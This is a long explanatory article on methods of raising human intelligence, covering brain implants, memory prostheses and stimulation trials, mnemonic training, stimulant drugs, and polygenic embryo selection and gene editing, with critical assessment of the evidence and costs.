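Angle still thinks implants need high data rates, partly because an implant may have to record millions of bits of brain activity to find the few that express an intention. Similarly, a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate that is only a few characters long. This is a sound argument for more electrodes, but it does not imply that the user will communicate faster.

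The other reason is that people care about experience as well as decisions. Angle imagines a fairground game in which players are shown a picture and throw a basketball into the left hoop if it shows a cat or the right hoop if it shows a dog. Each picture requires a one-bit decision. A paralysed player could announce the choice and let a robot make the throw, but would miss most of the fun.

The disagreement matters in practice for blind people. Several companies built implants that stimulate the retina with signals from a camera. Zheng and Meister report that the recipients all remained legally blind and that the major companies have since closed. They would rather have a computer describe the scene aloud, since people use so little of what they see. Angle agrees that spoken descriptions are probably more useful for now, but says they can't replace seeing your children's faces. Angle's company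 sells high-data-rate implants, so it has an interest in this argument, but the point about experience is still fair. It supports restoring lost abilities but doesn't change the estimate of how fast people think.

A slow link can also start a lot of work. At 10 bits a second, a person could give a 50-character instruction in about five seconds, and an AI agent might then work on it for hours. Neuralink has built a prototype in which a participant thinks "Hey Neuralink" and gives a task to Musk's AI model, Grok. Grok provides the extra capacity, and anyone with a keyboard can use it without surgery.

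### A million connections

The ten-bit limit applies to what people perceive, decide and do. Signals inside the brain are far more plentiful, and an implant could in principle carry some of them from one part of the brain to another. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) considers this more promising than linking a brain to a computer, because programmers don't know how to write software that makes use of a brain's half-formed thoughts. Neurons might learn by themselves to use new connections to other neurons.

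The argument relies partly on anatomy. White matter, the insulated axons that connect distant regions, makes up about half of a human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. These long axons take up space and use a lot of energy, so evolution presumably kept them because fast communication between regions helps people think. If so, adding electronic connections might help further. Benson-Tilsen guesses that wires would be faster and more compact than axons and use about as much energy.

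Present implants have fewer than 10,000 connections, and tsvibt thinks a major effect on problem-solving would probably require more than a million, though this threshold is an informed guess. For comparison, the optic nerve from one eye has about a million axons. Electrodes also would not reproduce the chemical feedback that passes between neurons at a synapse, which may be important for learning.

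Reaching a million could take a long time. In 2011 Stevenson and Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years. Going from 1,000 to a million takes about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so at that rate it would take

10 × 7 = 70 years,

or until the mid-2090s. This treats one channel as one neuron, which is only roughly true, because an electrode may pick up several neurons or none.

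Neuralink hopes to go much faster. McGill's *2026 Annual Report* gives Neuralink's targets as more than 3,000 channels in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and 25,000 in 2028. The number of channels would double about every eight months, and at that pace would reach a million in the early 2030s. McGill is a second-hand source, and the company's record so far gives little support for such rapid growth. Neuralink described a device with up to 3,072 electrodes in 2019, but in October 2026 its human implant still had 1,024. The plans it announced in January included an upgrade to 3,000.

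The US government's BRAIN Initiative once aimed to record from a million neurons at the same time. Precision Neuroscience, which makes a 1,024-channel film that lies on the surface of the brain, argues that researchers can achieve something equivalent by combining recordings from many people (Precision Neuroscience, 2026). It has already collected data from 87,342 electrodes in 70 patients. Combining recordings could make decoders better, but it would not give any one patient more connections.

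More connections also require more surgery. Neuralink's current threads carry 16 electrodes each, so a million electrodes would need 62,500 threads. tsvibt says that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record from, and that implanting millions of them would therefore be unsafe. If each electrode killed ten neurons, a million would kill 10 million, only about 0.01% of the brain's 86 billion. But the damage would be concentrated around the electrodes, in the tissue they are supposed to connect. The brain may not have spare neurons there. Zheng and Meister point out that a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of the visual field.

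Engineers are making implant surgery less invasive. In June 2026, for the first time in its trials, Neuralink inserted threads through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, while leaving it intact. Denser threads would reduce the number of insertions. Both changes would help patients long before anyone attempts a million connections.

No trial has reported that an implant improved a healthy person's reasoning. Neuralink's participants are paralyzed or have lost their speech, and its studies test whether the device is safe and lets them control computers and communicate. According to Contrary Research, the company planned as of November 2025 to explore voluntary implants for enhancement only after the technology had proved consistently safe in patients.

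## Improving memory inside the brain

Several research groups have tried to improve memory by stimulating the brain through implanted electrodes. Nearly all their volunteers had epilepsy, and doctors had already implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. Healthy people who want a better memory have cheaper options, such as practising a memory technique or taking a stimulant.

### Bridging a gap in the hippocampus

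People need the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each side of the brain, to form new memories of events. Someone with a damaged hippocampus may remember their childhood well but not a conversation from an hour ago. *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes how one region of the hippocampus, CA3, links the parts of an experience together, and another, CA1, combines CA3's signals with others and passes the result to the rest of the brain. If injury or disease weakens the connection from CA3 to CA1, new memories may not form properly.

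Theodore Berger, Dong Song and their colleagues at the University of Southern California (USC) designed a device to bridge that gap. It records spikes in CA3, predicts how CA1 should respond, and stimulates CA1 in the predicted pattern. For each CA1 neuron, the model calculates

voltage = effect of recent CA3 spikes + after-effect of the neuron's own recent spikes + random noise,

and predicts a spike whenever the voltage crosses a threshold. The effects don't simply add up, so two CA3 spikes close together may count for more or less than the same two spikes far apart.

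The researchers fit the model to recordings from trials in which the patient remembered correctly. The device imitates that patient's brain activity in those trials, without anyone having to work out what the spikes mean.

Researchers first tested a memory prosthesis in rats. *Memory Prosthesis*, a 2019 review, describes an experiment on rats with chemical damage to the link between CA3 and CA1, two regions of the hippocampus. The rats got less than half of the trials in a memory task right without the device and over 90% right with it.

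### The first human trial

Hampson, Song and colleagues tested the model in people (*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, 2018). Eight epilepsy patients took part, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for the work, according to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018).

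In the first test, a patient saw a simple image, such as a block of colour, waited while the screen went blank, and then picked the image out of four or five. The team recorded the patient's neurons during one session, fitted the model, and stimulated CA1 in a later session while the patient was looking at the image. Scores were 37% higher than baseline. In the second test, patients had to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and scores were 35% higher. Each patient also did trials with no stimulation and trials with random pulses. The random pulses did not help.

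These are relative gains in a test score. A patient who would normally get 60% of the answers right would get 82% right after a 37% improvement. Patients remembered more of the images, but the trial did not measure how much the brain can store.

### Larger trials and worse results

Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, analysed 25 patients from the same pool. Some received the original kind of stimulation. Others received a fixed pattern for each category of image, such as animals or tools. The researchers derived these patterns from each patient's own brain activity while the patient looked at images in that category. The table combines the results for both kinds of stimulation.

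| Patients | Correct without stimulation | Correct with stimulation | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 with impaired memory | 61.9% | 75.5% | 22% |
| 12 with normal memory | 76.1% | 83.0% | 9% |

The best evidence that the pattern matters comes from the five patients with impaired memory who received the original kind of stimulation. The model's patterns raised their scores from 55% to 73%, while random pulses through the same electrodes lowered them to 40%. Electricity alone therefore cannot explain the improvement, though the group was small.

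The overall averages are less trustworthy because the researchers left out buildings, one of the five image categories. Stimulation had consistently worsened memory for buildings, and the researchers decided that the category, which ranged from churches to bridges, was badly designed. They may be right, but dropping a category after seeing bad results for it makes the average look better.

Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) included buildings again in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, a separate paper from the similarly titled 2018 one. They tested the fixed patterns in 14 patients and analysed each patient's results separately for each category, which gave 67 patient-category combinations with enough data. Memory improved significantly in nine combinations and worsened significantly in five. With all categories combined, three patients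 improved and four got worse.

Patterns for the wrong category, such as a building pattern while the patient looked at a plant, improved memory in seven combinations and harmed it in nine. If the patterns carried information about categories, the wrong ones should have helped much less often than the right ones. The researchers concluded that the patterns were less specific than intended.

The study was also too small to support firm conclusions. Each patient typically had six or seven trials with the right pattern in each category. The researchers estimated their statistical power at about 10%, so they would miss about nine out of ten real effects of the size they were looking for. At the usual 5% threshold, 67 comparisons would produce three or four significant results by chance.

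The 2022 and 2024 papers are not independent either, since 12 of the 14 people in the later paper were also in the earlier one, judging by the patients' code names. The recognition test had slightly different scoring rules in each paper, and one patient's memory was classified as normal in 2022 but mildly impaired in 2024. With groups this small, such choices can change the result.

They also help explain the highest figure quoted for memory improvement. USC Viterbi's *Turning Memory Loss into a Distant Memory* (2024) reports that the prosthesis improved memory by 11% to 54%. Those figures match the smallest and largest significant gains among the subgroups in the 2022 paper, and the largest gain comes from only two patients.

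The USC team said in October 2024 that it planned new human studies within one or two years. In *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still treat the 2018 results from eight patients as the human evidence for this kind of device. They say nobody has yet shown that the 35% gain holds for larger groups or other tasks.

### Stimulating only when memory is failing

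A second group, led by the psychologist Michael Kahana at the University of Pennsylvania, does not try to write a pattern into the hippocampus. Penn Today's *A ‘breakthrough’ to restore memory* (2026) traces the work to Kahana's visit to an epilepsy ward in the late 1990s, where the hospital deleted most of its brain recordings every night because it had nowhere to store them. Kahana later found that such recordings can predict whether a person will remember something.

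In these experiments, patients study lists of words and later recall as many as they can. Software learns what a patient's brain activity looks like when they are about to forget a word, and the electrodes deliver a brief burst to the side of the temporal lobe only at those moments. Researchers call this closed-loop stimulation.

*Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* (Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues, 2026) analysed 61 sessions with 50 epilepsy patients. Closed-loop stimulation improved recall by 12.4% on average, while stimulation at random times had no reliable effect. It worked best at sites strongly connected to other regions that people use to memorise words. A 2025 conference abstract, *Biomarker-Guided Brain Stimulation for Memory Loss*, reports reliable benefits in 47 patients, tested double-blind against sham stimulation.

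Timing and location matter because stimulation can easily do harm. In *Hippocampal stimulation reveals causal role of persistent neural activity*, Daume, Yebra and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus of 30 patients in two-second bursts, at 50 pulses a second, while the patients held images in mind. The patients became slower and less accurate. Mo and colleagues also cite a trial in which 42 people with mild Alzheimer's disease had their fornix, a bundle of fibres leading out of the hippocampus, stimulated. The trial failed to meet its main goal.

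Kahana's company, Nia Therapeutics, is turning the method into a permanent implant with 60 channels in four brain regions. In March 2026 the company announced that the FDA had given the device Breakthrough status, which brings closer contact with the regulator and a faster review. The company cites a 19% improvement in recall among epilepsy patients who had also had a serious head injury. At that rate, a patient who normally recalls ten words would recall about twelve.

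That result came from temporary research equipment. Nia has tested the implant itself in three sheep, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *ابتكار واعد لعلاج فقدان الذاكرة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the company is preparing for clinical trials in 2027.

### Why healthy people may gain less

Epilepsy patients are convenient volunteers because the memory experiments require no extra surgery, but their brains are unusual. In eight of the 14 patients in the 2024 trial, seizures started in the hippocampus, the structure the researchers were stimulating. Patients in these trials were also in hospital and taking at least some of their anti-seizure drugs.

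People with poor memories seem to benefit most. Zhang and colleagues found that closed-loop stimulation improved recall by 21.5% in patients who normally remembered less than about 30% of the words. Patients above that level gained 2.8%, which could easily be chance.

Some of this difference could be regression to the mean. A patient who happens to do badly on the lists without stimulation will tend to do better on the next lists whatever the electrodes do. But this should also have happened with randomly timed stimulation, where the researchers found no significant link between baseline memory and improvement. Regression to the mean is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, although there were only 22 sessions with random stimulation.

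The similar contrast in the 2022 hippocampal trial is weaker than it looks, because patients with normal memory already got 76% of the answers right and had less room to improve. Stimulation removed 36% of the errors in the impaired group and 29% in the normal group, so by this measure the two groups gained almost equally. The word-recall experiments are a better guide to what a healthy person could expect, because even the better patients forgot many of the words and had room to improve.

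Stimulation could also make a good memory worse. Scientific American's *Memory-Boosting Devices Tested in Humans* reports the Pennsylvania team's finding that stimulation helped when a person's memory was working poorly and interfered when it was working well. The closed-loop system was designed around that finding. A healthy person has fewer lapses for the device to correct, and a badly timed burst could do damage.

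Only a trial in healthy people could answer the question properly, but it would expose them to the risk of bleeding or infection so that they might remember a few more words from a list. Mo and colleagues exclude enhancement from their review because there is no ethical consensus on it.

### The method of loci

The method of loci is more than two thousand years old and needs no equipment. A person imagines a familiar route, such as the way from their front door to their bedroom, and places a vivid image of each item at a point along it. To remember a list beginning with "herring" and "trumpet", they might picture a herring hanging from the door knocker and a trumpet in the umbrella stand. They recall the list by imagining the walk again.

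Dresler and colleagues (2017), in *Mnemonic Training Reshapes Brain Networks to Support Superior Memory*, tested mnemonic training on 51 people who had never used such techniques. One group practised in 40 daily half-hour sessions over six weeks. A second group spent the same time on a working-memory exercise, and a third did no training. Before training, participants remembered 26 to 30 words from a list of 72. Afterwards, the first group remembered 35 more words than before, compared with 11 for the working-memory group and 7 for the group with no training.

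The untrained group's improvement presumably came from taking the test a second time. Subtracting it leaves a gain of 28 words, about equal to the starting score. Four months later, without further training, the loci group still remembered 22 more words than at the start.

That gain is much larger than any memory implant has achieved, and it occurred in healthy people. However, the tests were different, and a list of unrelated words is ideal material for the method. Brain scans showed that the training made participants' connectivity patterns more like those of competitive memorisers. *Metamemory*, a 2022 review, describes another training study, by Wagner and colleagues, in which the method also made memories last longer.

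*Mnemonic-trained brain tuning to a regular odd-even pattern subserves digit memory* (2023) describes children who spent 22 days learning to turn digits into images. Their short-term memory improved, but the benefit hardly extended beyond what they had practised.

*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student who practised memorising digits for about 230 hours. The number he could repeat after hearing them once rose from 7 to 79, largely because he learned to treat groups of digits as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat only about six. He had learned an efficient code that worked only for digits, and his underlying short-term memory had not grown.

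The method of loci is more flexible, since people can make an image of almost any concrete thing. It still takes effort every time, and it does little to help people follow a difficult argument or remember where they left their keys.

### Drugs

Methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil treats excessive sleepiness. Many students take these drugs hoping to study better. *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement* notes that their effectiveness remains uncertain and that taking stimulants without a prescription carries medical and psychiatric risks.

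The most useful review of studies in healthy people is *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* by Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020). They combined placebo-controlled trials and reported the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. Methylphenidate improved recall by 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 67th percentile. Modafinil improved performance across all the tests by 0.12, enough to move the same person to about the 55th. Dextroamphetamine had no significant effect.

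An earlier meta-analysis by Repantis and colleagues also found that methylphenidate had some effect on memory, but found no significant improvement in attention or executive function (the ability to plan and control one's actions), according to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* (2018).

Most skilled work is more complex than laboratory tests of recall. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 healthy people all three drugs and a placebo on different occasions and asked them to solve knapsack problems. Each item in these problems has a weight and a value, and the player must pack the most valuable combination that stays under a weight limit. There is no easy rule for finding the best combination, so people have to search for it.

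Participants spent longer on each problem and tried more moves when on the drugs, but the value of what they packed fell. They found the best possible solution about half the time, with or without drugs. People who had done better than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and vice versa. Bowman and colleagues attribute this to more random searching.

The knapsack task hardly tests memory, so these results do not contradict the gains in recall. They suggest, however, that a student who takes methylphenidate might remember more of a textbook but do worse on the problems at the end of the chapter.

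### What each method costs

Nia has not published a price for its implant. The closest comparison is Neuralink's device and surgery, estimated at up to $50,000. The other prices in the table are rough estimates. Training is valued at $60 an hour, the wage used earlier for skilled work.

| Method | Cost per person | Gain in test score | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal prosthesis | Perhaps $50,000 | 35% in the first trial, less in later ones | Tested up to 75 minutes after stimulation |
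| Closed-loop stimulation | Perhaps $50,000 | 12% on average, about 3% with a better memory | Tested within a session |
| Method of loci | 20 hours, or $1,200 of time | About 100% on word lists | Most of it remained after four months |
| Methylphenidate | A few dollars a dose | 0.43 standard deviations in recall | Hours |

The two implants have short entries in the last column because surgeons removed the electrodes soon after the tests. In the 2022 trial, they removed them the day after the final session. A permanent implant could keep stimulating the brain for years, but nobody knows whether the benefit would last or whether the brain would adapt to the stimulation.

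It is also unclear whether a second implant would add anything. In the 2024 trial, nearly all the improvements were in patients with stimulation on both sides of the brain. But three of the four patients with electrodes on only one side had intact memories, so they may have improved less because they had less to gain, not because they lacked a second electrode. Larger drug doses are not reliably better either. Stimulants tend to help up to a moderate dose and then impair thinking, as well as causing insomnia and a faster heartbeat. More practice with the method of loci does keep helping, and competitive memorisers train for years, but they get better only at memorising the kinds of material they practise.

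## Choosing and editing genes for intelligence

Genes affect how a brain grows, whereas drugs, electrodes and memory training act on one that has already grown. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can now pay a company to predict which of their embryos would become the most intelligent adult. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a 2024 review, describes how the testing works. Five to seven days after fertilisation, a clinic removes a few cells from the outer layer of each embryo. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells, and software scores it. The parents then choose which embryo to transfer to the womb, without any change to its DNA.

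### How a polygenic score works

Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. To find them, researchers test hundreds of thousands of people, read each person's DNA at a large number of points, and look for variants that are a little more common among people with high results. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects. If a person has x copies of a variant (none, one or two) and each copy has an estimated effect w, then

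score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

A score's accuracy is usually measured as the share of the variation in test results that it predicts, which is the square of its correlation with those results. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, put that share at about 5% for intelligence. A later paper, *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, puts it at up to 11%. Herasight, a company that screens embryos, reports 16.4% for its own score in *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*.

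These figures are high for the field. In The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev, a critic of the industry, cites a study of 813 traits. The genetic scores in that study predicted an average of 1.6% of the variation, while a model using only age, sex and ancestry predicted 7.5%.

Bigger studies produce better scores, but only up to a point. Karavani and colleagues give an approximate rule:

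r² = h² / (1 + M / (N × h²)).

Here r² is the share of variation the score predicts, N is the number of people in the study, M is the effective number of genetic markers, and h² is the share of variation that common variants account for. r² cannot exceed h², however large N becomes. *The differential effects of common and rare genetic variants on cognitive performance* cites an estimate of 0.20 for h². Twin studies suggest that all genetic differences account for about 0.6 of the variation among adults. Much of the gap probably comes from rare variants, which current studies mostly miss.

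Embryos from one couple are siblings, and scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. One reason is that siblings' scores vary less. Only half of the variance in scores is within families, so the standard deviation among siblings is √½, or about 71%, of the population's.

The other reason is that genetic scores reflect more than the effects of a child's own genes. Parents who carry many favourable variants also tend to have more education and money, which benefit their children. People with similar ancestry often live in similar places and circumstances. Siblings share a home and ancestry, so these influences don help a score predict which sibling will do better on a test. Herasight's researchers studied 4,642 pairs of siblings and found that a given difference in genetic score was associated with a difference in test results 88% as large as the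 one between unrelated people.

That is a small loss, and it would be good news for the industry if outsiders could check it. A paper about the score, by Tobias Wolfram and colleagues, gives the same 88% (its abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, 2026). The journal accepted the paper but attached an *Editor's Note* because the company had not disclosed its algorithm. The editor wrote that without those details, nobody can independently verify how much variation the score predicts, although readers can check other key findings.

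### The gain from choosing the best of ten

Suppose a couple has n embryos. Their scores scatter around the average of the parents' scores in roughly a bell curve. Let E(n) be the expected maximum of n random draws from such a curve, in standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain from picking the top embryo instead of a random one is

gain = E(n) × r × 15 × √½ IQ points.

The correlation r converts a difference in score into an expected difference in IQ, 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and √½ is there because the embryos are siblings. For ten embryos E(n) is 1.54, and a score that predicts 12% of the variation has a correlation of √0.12, or 0.346. So

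1.54 × 0.346 × 15 × 0.707 ≈ 5.7 points.

This estimate needs two corrections. First, scores predict differences between siblings less well, and multiplying by Herasight's 88% to allow for this leaves 5.0 points. Second, some embryos do not lead to a birth. Doctors generally transfer one at a time, starting with the best and moving to the second best if that fails. If each embryo has a 50% chance of success, whatever its score, the average gain falls to 3.6 points. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of embryos.

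| Embryos | Gain by the formula | Allowing for weaker sibling prediction | Allowing for failed transfers too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 8.1 | 7.2 |

A typical IVF cycle yields about five usable embryos, so the first row is the most realistic. Older parents have fewer to choose from, because 35% of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the mother is 35, and 60% when she is 40. The gain grows much more slowly than the number of embryos. Karavani and colleagues used an approximation and estimated that 1,000 embryos would give 1.7 times the gain from ten. Using the exact expected maximums, the figure is 2.1 times.

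Karavani and colleagues simulated embryos because they had no real ones to follow. They paired Greek volunteers with known genomes into 500 couples, generated virtual children for them, and scored the children with a predictor that captured 4.3% of the variation in IQ. The average gain was about 3 IQ points when choosing among ten embryos and 2.5 when choosing among five.

They also studied 28 real families with up to 20 grown-up children each, using height, which is much easier to predict than IQ. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven families, and was shorter than the family average in five. In one of their more optimistic examples for IQ, selection raises a child's expected IQ from 100 to 106, but the child still has about a one in four chance of scoring below 100.

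Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, had been more hopeful. In their simulation of 10 million couples, choosing the best of ten embryos gave an average gain of 11.5 IQ points (result reproduced in Interweave Consulting, 2016). They assumed that the embryos' predicted IQs would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. By the formula above, this requires a score that predicts half of all variation in IQ, far more than any existing score does. Even so, they expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

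Others have estimated the most that selection could gain using scores based on common variants. Branwen (2016), in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, assumed that common variants explain about 33% of the variation and got 9 points from ten embryos. Gusev's simulation in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* (The Infinitesimal) gave 6. The formula gives 7.3 with h² at 0.20, before either correction. The gap between these figures depends mostly on how much of the variation common variants directly cause, which larger sibling studies should settle.

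### What the companies sell

In 2021 Genomic Prediction announced the first baby selected with polygenic scores, which it used only to predict disease. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, whose author discloses a conflict of interest, Nucleus Genomics began predicting embryos' IQ in mid-2025. Herasight followed a month later with a predictor that it said gave a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points.

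In late 2025, Nucleus charged $8,999 to analyse up to 20 embryos, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. A customer in CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* paid about $10,000, and Faster, Please!'s *Why 'great genes' matter for the American economy* cites industry prices of up to $50,000. These prices exclude IVF. At $8,999, and using the corrected gains in the table, parents with ten embryos would pay about $2,500 for each expected IQ point, and parents with five about $4,200. That is little compared with what they will spend on raising and educating the child, and the price also includes predictions about disease.

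In September 2026 Nucleus announced a new model, Vitruvian, and advertised a gain of 14 IQ points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who don't test their embryos would get an average one, not the worst, so the relevant gain is half as large. Nucleus says its score predicts 19% of the variation between siblings, and the formula then gives

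1.54 × √0.19 × 15 × 0.707 ≈ 7.1 points.

So the company's arithmetic holds up, but the 19% is in doubt. It includes an adjustment for the unreliability of the short reasoning test that the volunteers took. The adjustment is legitimate, because a noisy test makes any predictor look worse than it is, but its accuracy depends on estimating the noise correctly.

A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. The company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic screening was unproven and that clinics should not yet use it.

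Selecting for intelligence may also change other traits. Variants that raise IQ tend to lower the risk of most psychiatric disorders but, according to Karavani and colleagues, also tend to raise the risk of autism and anorexia. Selecting for several traits at once reduces the gain in each. With T unrelated traits of equal weight, the gain in each falls by a factor of √T, so selecting for four traits halves it. The genetic scores work best for people of European descent, because most of the volunteers in the studies behind them were European.

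In 2019, much of Europe allowed embryo testing only when there was a high risk of a serious medical condition, and Israel and China did not permit selection for traits. The United States had no such restrictions, which helps explain why the companies are there.

Testing embryos takes weeks, but any benefit takes two decades or more to appear because the child must first grow up and go to school. The baby announced in 2021 will not turn 18 until about the end of the 2030s. All the evidence so far comes from the genomes of people conceived naturally, and no study has measured a gain in adults whose parents chose them as embryos for intelligence.

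### Selecting many times over

Choosing once from a small batch will never raise intelligence much. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has written a technical survey of stronger methods and, in a discussion with readers, estimated that picking the best of 10,000 sperm and then the best of ten embryos would add about 13 IQ points. This might cost several hundred thousand dollars, and someone would first have to find a way to read a sperm's DNA without destroying the sperm.

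A more powerful idea is to breed from the best embryos without waiting for them to grow up. *Iterated embryo selection* credits Carl Shulman with first describing it in 2009. A laboratory would score a batch of embryos, take stem cells from the best, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, and repeat. Several generations of selection would take a fraction of the time a person takes to mature, and heritable traits might rise by several standard deviations. Sparrow (2013) examined the ethics of the same procedure in *In vitro eugenics*.

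Benson-Tilsen prefers a version that does without the intermediate embryos. Meiosis is the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm. It shuffles a cell's paired chromosomes and gives each new cell a single set. If a laboratory could make cells go through meiosis in a dish, it could keep those with the best scores, fuse them in pairs and start again. Benson-Tilsen estimates that this could raise the polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months, for very roughly $100,000. A score that predicts 12% of the variation has a correlation with IQ of just over a third, so the expected gain is at least

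10 × ⅓ × 15 = 50 IQ points,

or 3.3 standard deviations. These are the author's own estimates. They come from simulations of a simplified model, and Benson-Tilsen is not a biologist.

Weaker prediction between siblings would not change the result much. Herasight's within-family effect of 0.355 is slightly higher than a third and would give 53 points. The estimate's main weakness is its assumption that the effects of variants keep adding up. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 10²³ would have a score ten standard deviations above the mean. No such person has ever lived, and nobody knows what so many IQ-raising variants would do together. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that pushing a trait far beyond its natural range could be dangerous.

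### The missing epigenetic step

Even a cell with the ideal genome could not yet become a healthy baby. Every cell in the body has nearly the same DNA, but each cell's epigenetic state (the chemical marks on its DNA and the way the DNA is packed) determines which genes are active. For some genes, an embryo needs one active copy and one silent copy, depending on which came from the egg and which from the sperm. The marks that control this, called imprints, are added as eggs and sperm develop, and a stem cell from a laboratory dish does not have the right ones.

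Benson-Tilsen's *Methods for strong human germline engineering* identifies this as the main bottleneck, ahead of the quality of polygenic scores and the difficulty of assembling the genome. The most natural solution is to take stem cells through the body's whole process of making eggs. In 2016 Hikabe and colleagues did this in mice. They grew early egg cells alongside ovarian tissue from mouse embryos, fertilised the resulting eggs, and got apparently healthy pups that were fertile.

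Researchers have taken human cells only part of the way to becoming eggs. They can turn an adult's skin or blood cells into stem cells, and stem cells into cells resembling the forerunners of eggs. In a 2020 experiment by Yamashiro and colleagues, the second step took about two and a half months, and around 10% of the cells completed it. Doctors can also mature nearly finished eggs from a woman's stored ovarian tissue, and children have been born as a result. Nobody has taken human cells through the stages in between in the lab, and scientists believe the mother's imprints form during those stages.

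A partial success could be worse than a failure because, as one reader of the survey warned, the abnormalities might be too mild to end the pregnancy but severe enough to make the child suffer. Scientists would therefore have to test the method thoroughly in animals, probably including monkeys. This would add to the delay, which already includes the years a child takes to grow up.

### Editing embryos and adults

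Gene editing would write the desired variants directly into the DNA. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui used the editing tool CRISPR on human embryos. Three children were born as a result, and He Jiankui was imprisoned for three years for the work. CRISPR cuts through the DNA. When Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University tried it on embryos in 2020, the embryos failed to repair about half of the cuts, and some lost a whole chromosome.

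Egli's group has since had much better results with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA and nicks only one strand. The New York Times (2026) reports that the group altered two genes, sometimes both in the same embryo, without the large-scale damage seen earlier. Some embryos became mosaics, with both edited and unedited cells. Egli thinks an embryo could tolerate perhaps three to five edits. That might be enough to prevent a disease caused by one faulty gene, but it would do almost nothing for intelligence. If each edit added a quarter of an IQ point, five edits would add 1.25 points.

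*How to Make Superbabies*, a plan by two people who hope to found the field, calls for heritable editing on a much larger scale. A laboratory could edit cultured stem cells in many rounds and discard any that went wrong, but it would then face the epigenetic problem again. Editing also requires better knowledge of which variants have an effect than selection does. The variant in a polygenic score is often only a neighbour of the one that has the effect. Selection passes on the stretch of DNA containing both, but editing the neighbour alone may do nothing.

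Adults might in principle have their brain cells edited, which would avoid the twenty-year wait. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for the gain is 2 to 3 standard deviations. Many of the relevant genes act in childhood and are inactive by adulthood, and the periods when the brain learns most easily have passed. Editing tools would also have to reach a large share of the brain's neurons, and they can damage DNA in any cell they enter.

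### Would evolution have done it already?

If intelligence helped our ancestors survive and have children, any easy way of increasing it should already have spread. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law. Any change that evolution could have made to human brains but didn't must have been useless or harmful for leaving descendants. The argument counts against simple treatments, such as a drug that raises the level of a chemical the body could easily have made more of.

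The argument that evolution would already have made any easy improvement to intelligence counts less against genetic selection. Harmful mutations arise in every generation and natural selection removes them slowly, so everyone carries many that do slight damage. Choosing among embryos removes them faster. People also have resources that their ancestors lacked. A brain that used more energy would have been a serious handicap in a famine but would hardly matter to someone with plenty of food, and caesarean delivery relaxes the limit on skull size. Evolution also favours whatever leaves the most descendants, while people may accept having fewer children in exchange for a better mind.

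The genetic evidence is mixed on whether variants linked to higher IQ also do harm. Their overlap with variants linked to a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders suggests that many do not, at least to mental health, but their overlap with variants linked to autism and anorexia suggests that some do. Strong selection in particular can cause harm. Breeders who selected dairy cattle for milk production and broiler chickens for growth also caused serious health problems in the animals.

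### The case for enhancing people first

Some of the keenest supporters of this research are worried about AI. Undark (2026) describes a gathering held by the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit that Benson-Tilsen co-founded, at a venue used by the community around the online forum LessWrong. In *New Paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, called iterated embryo selection strategically relevant to its work.

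Benson-Tilsen argues that building a superhuman AI safely involves philosophical problems too hard for anyone now alive to solve in time, and proposes creating many people whose ability is seven standard deviations above the mean. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance. If the bell curve holds that far out, about one in 20,000 children would reach it after a shift of 3.3 standard deviations, so the plan needs either a stronger method or a great many children.

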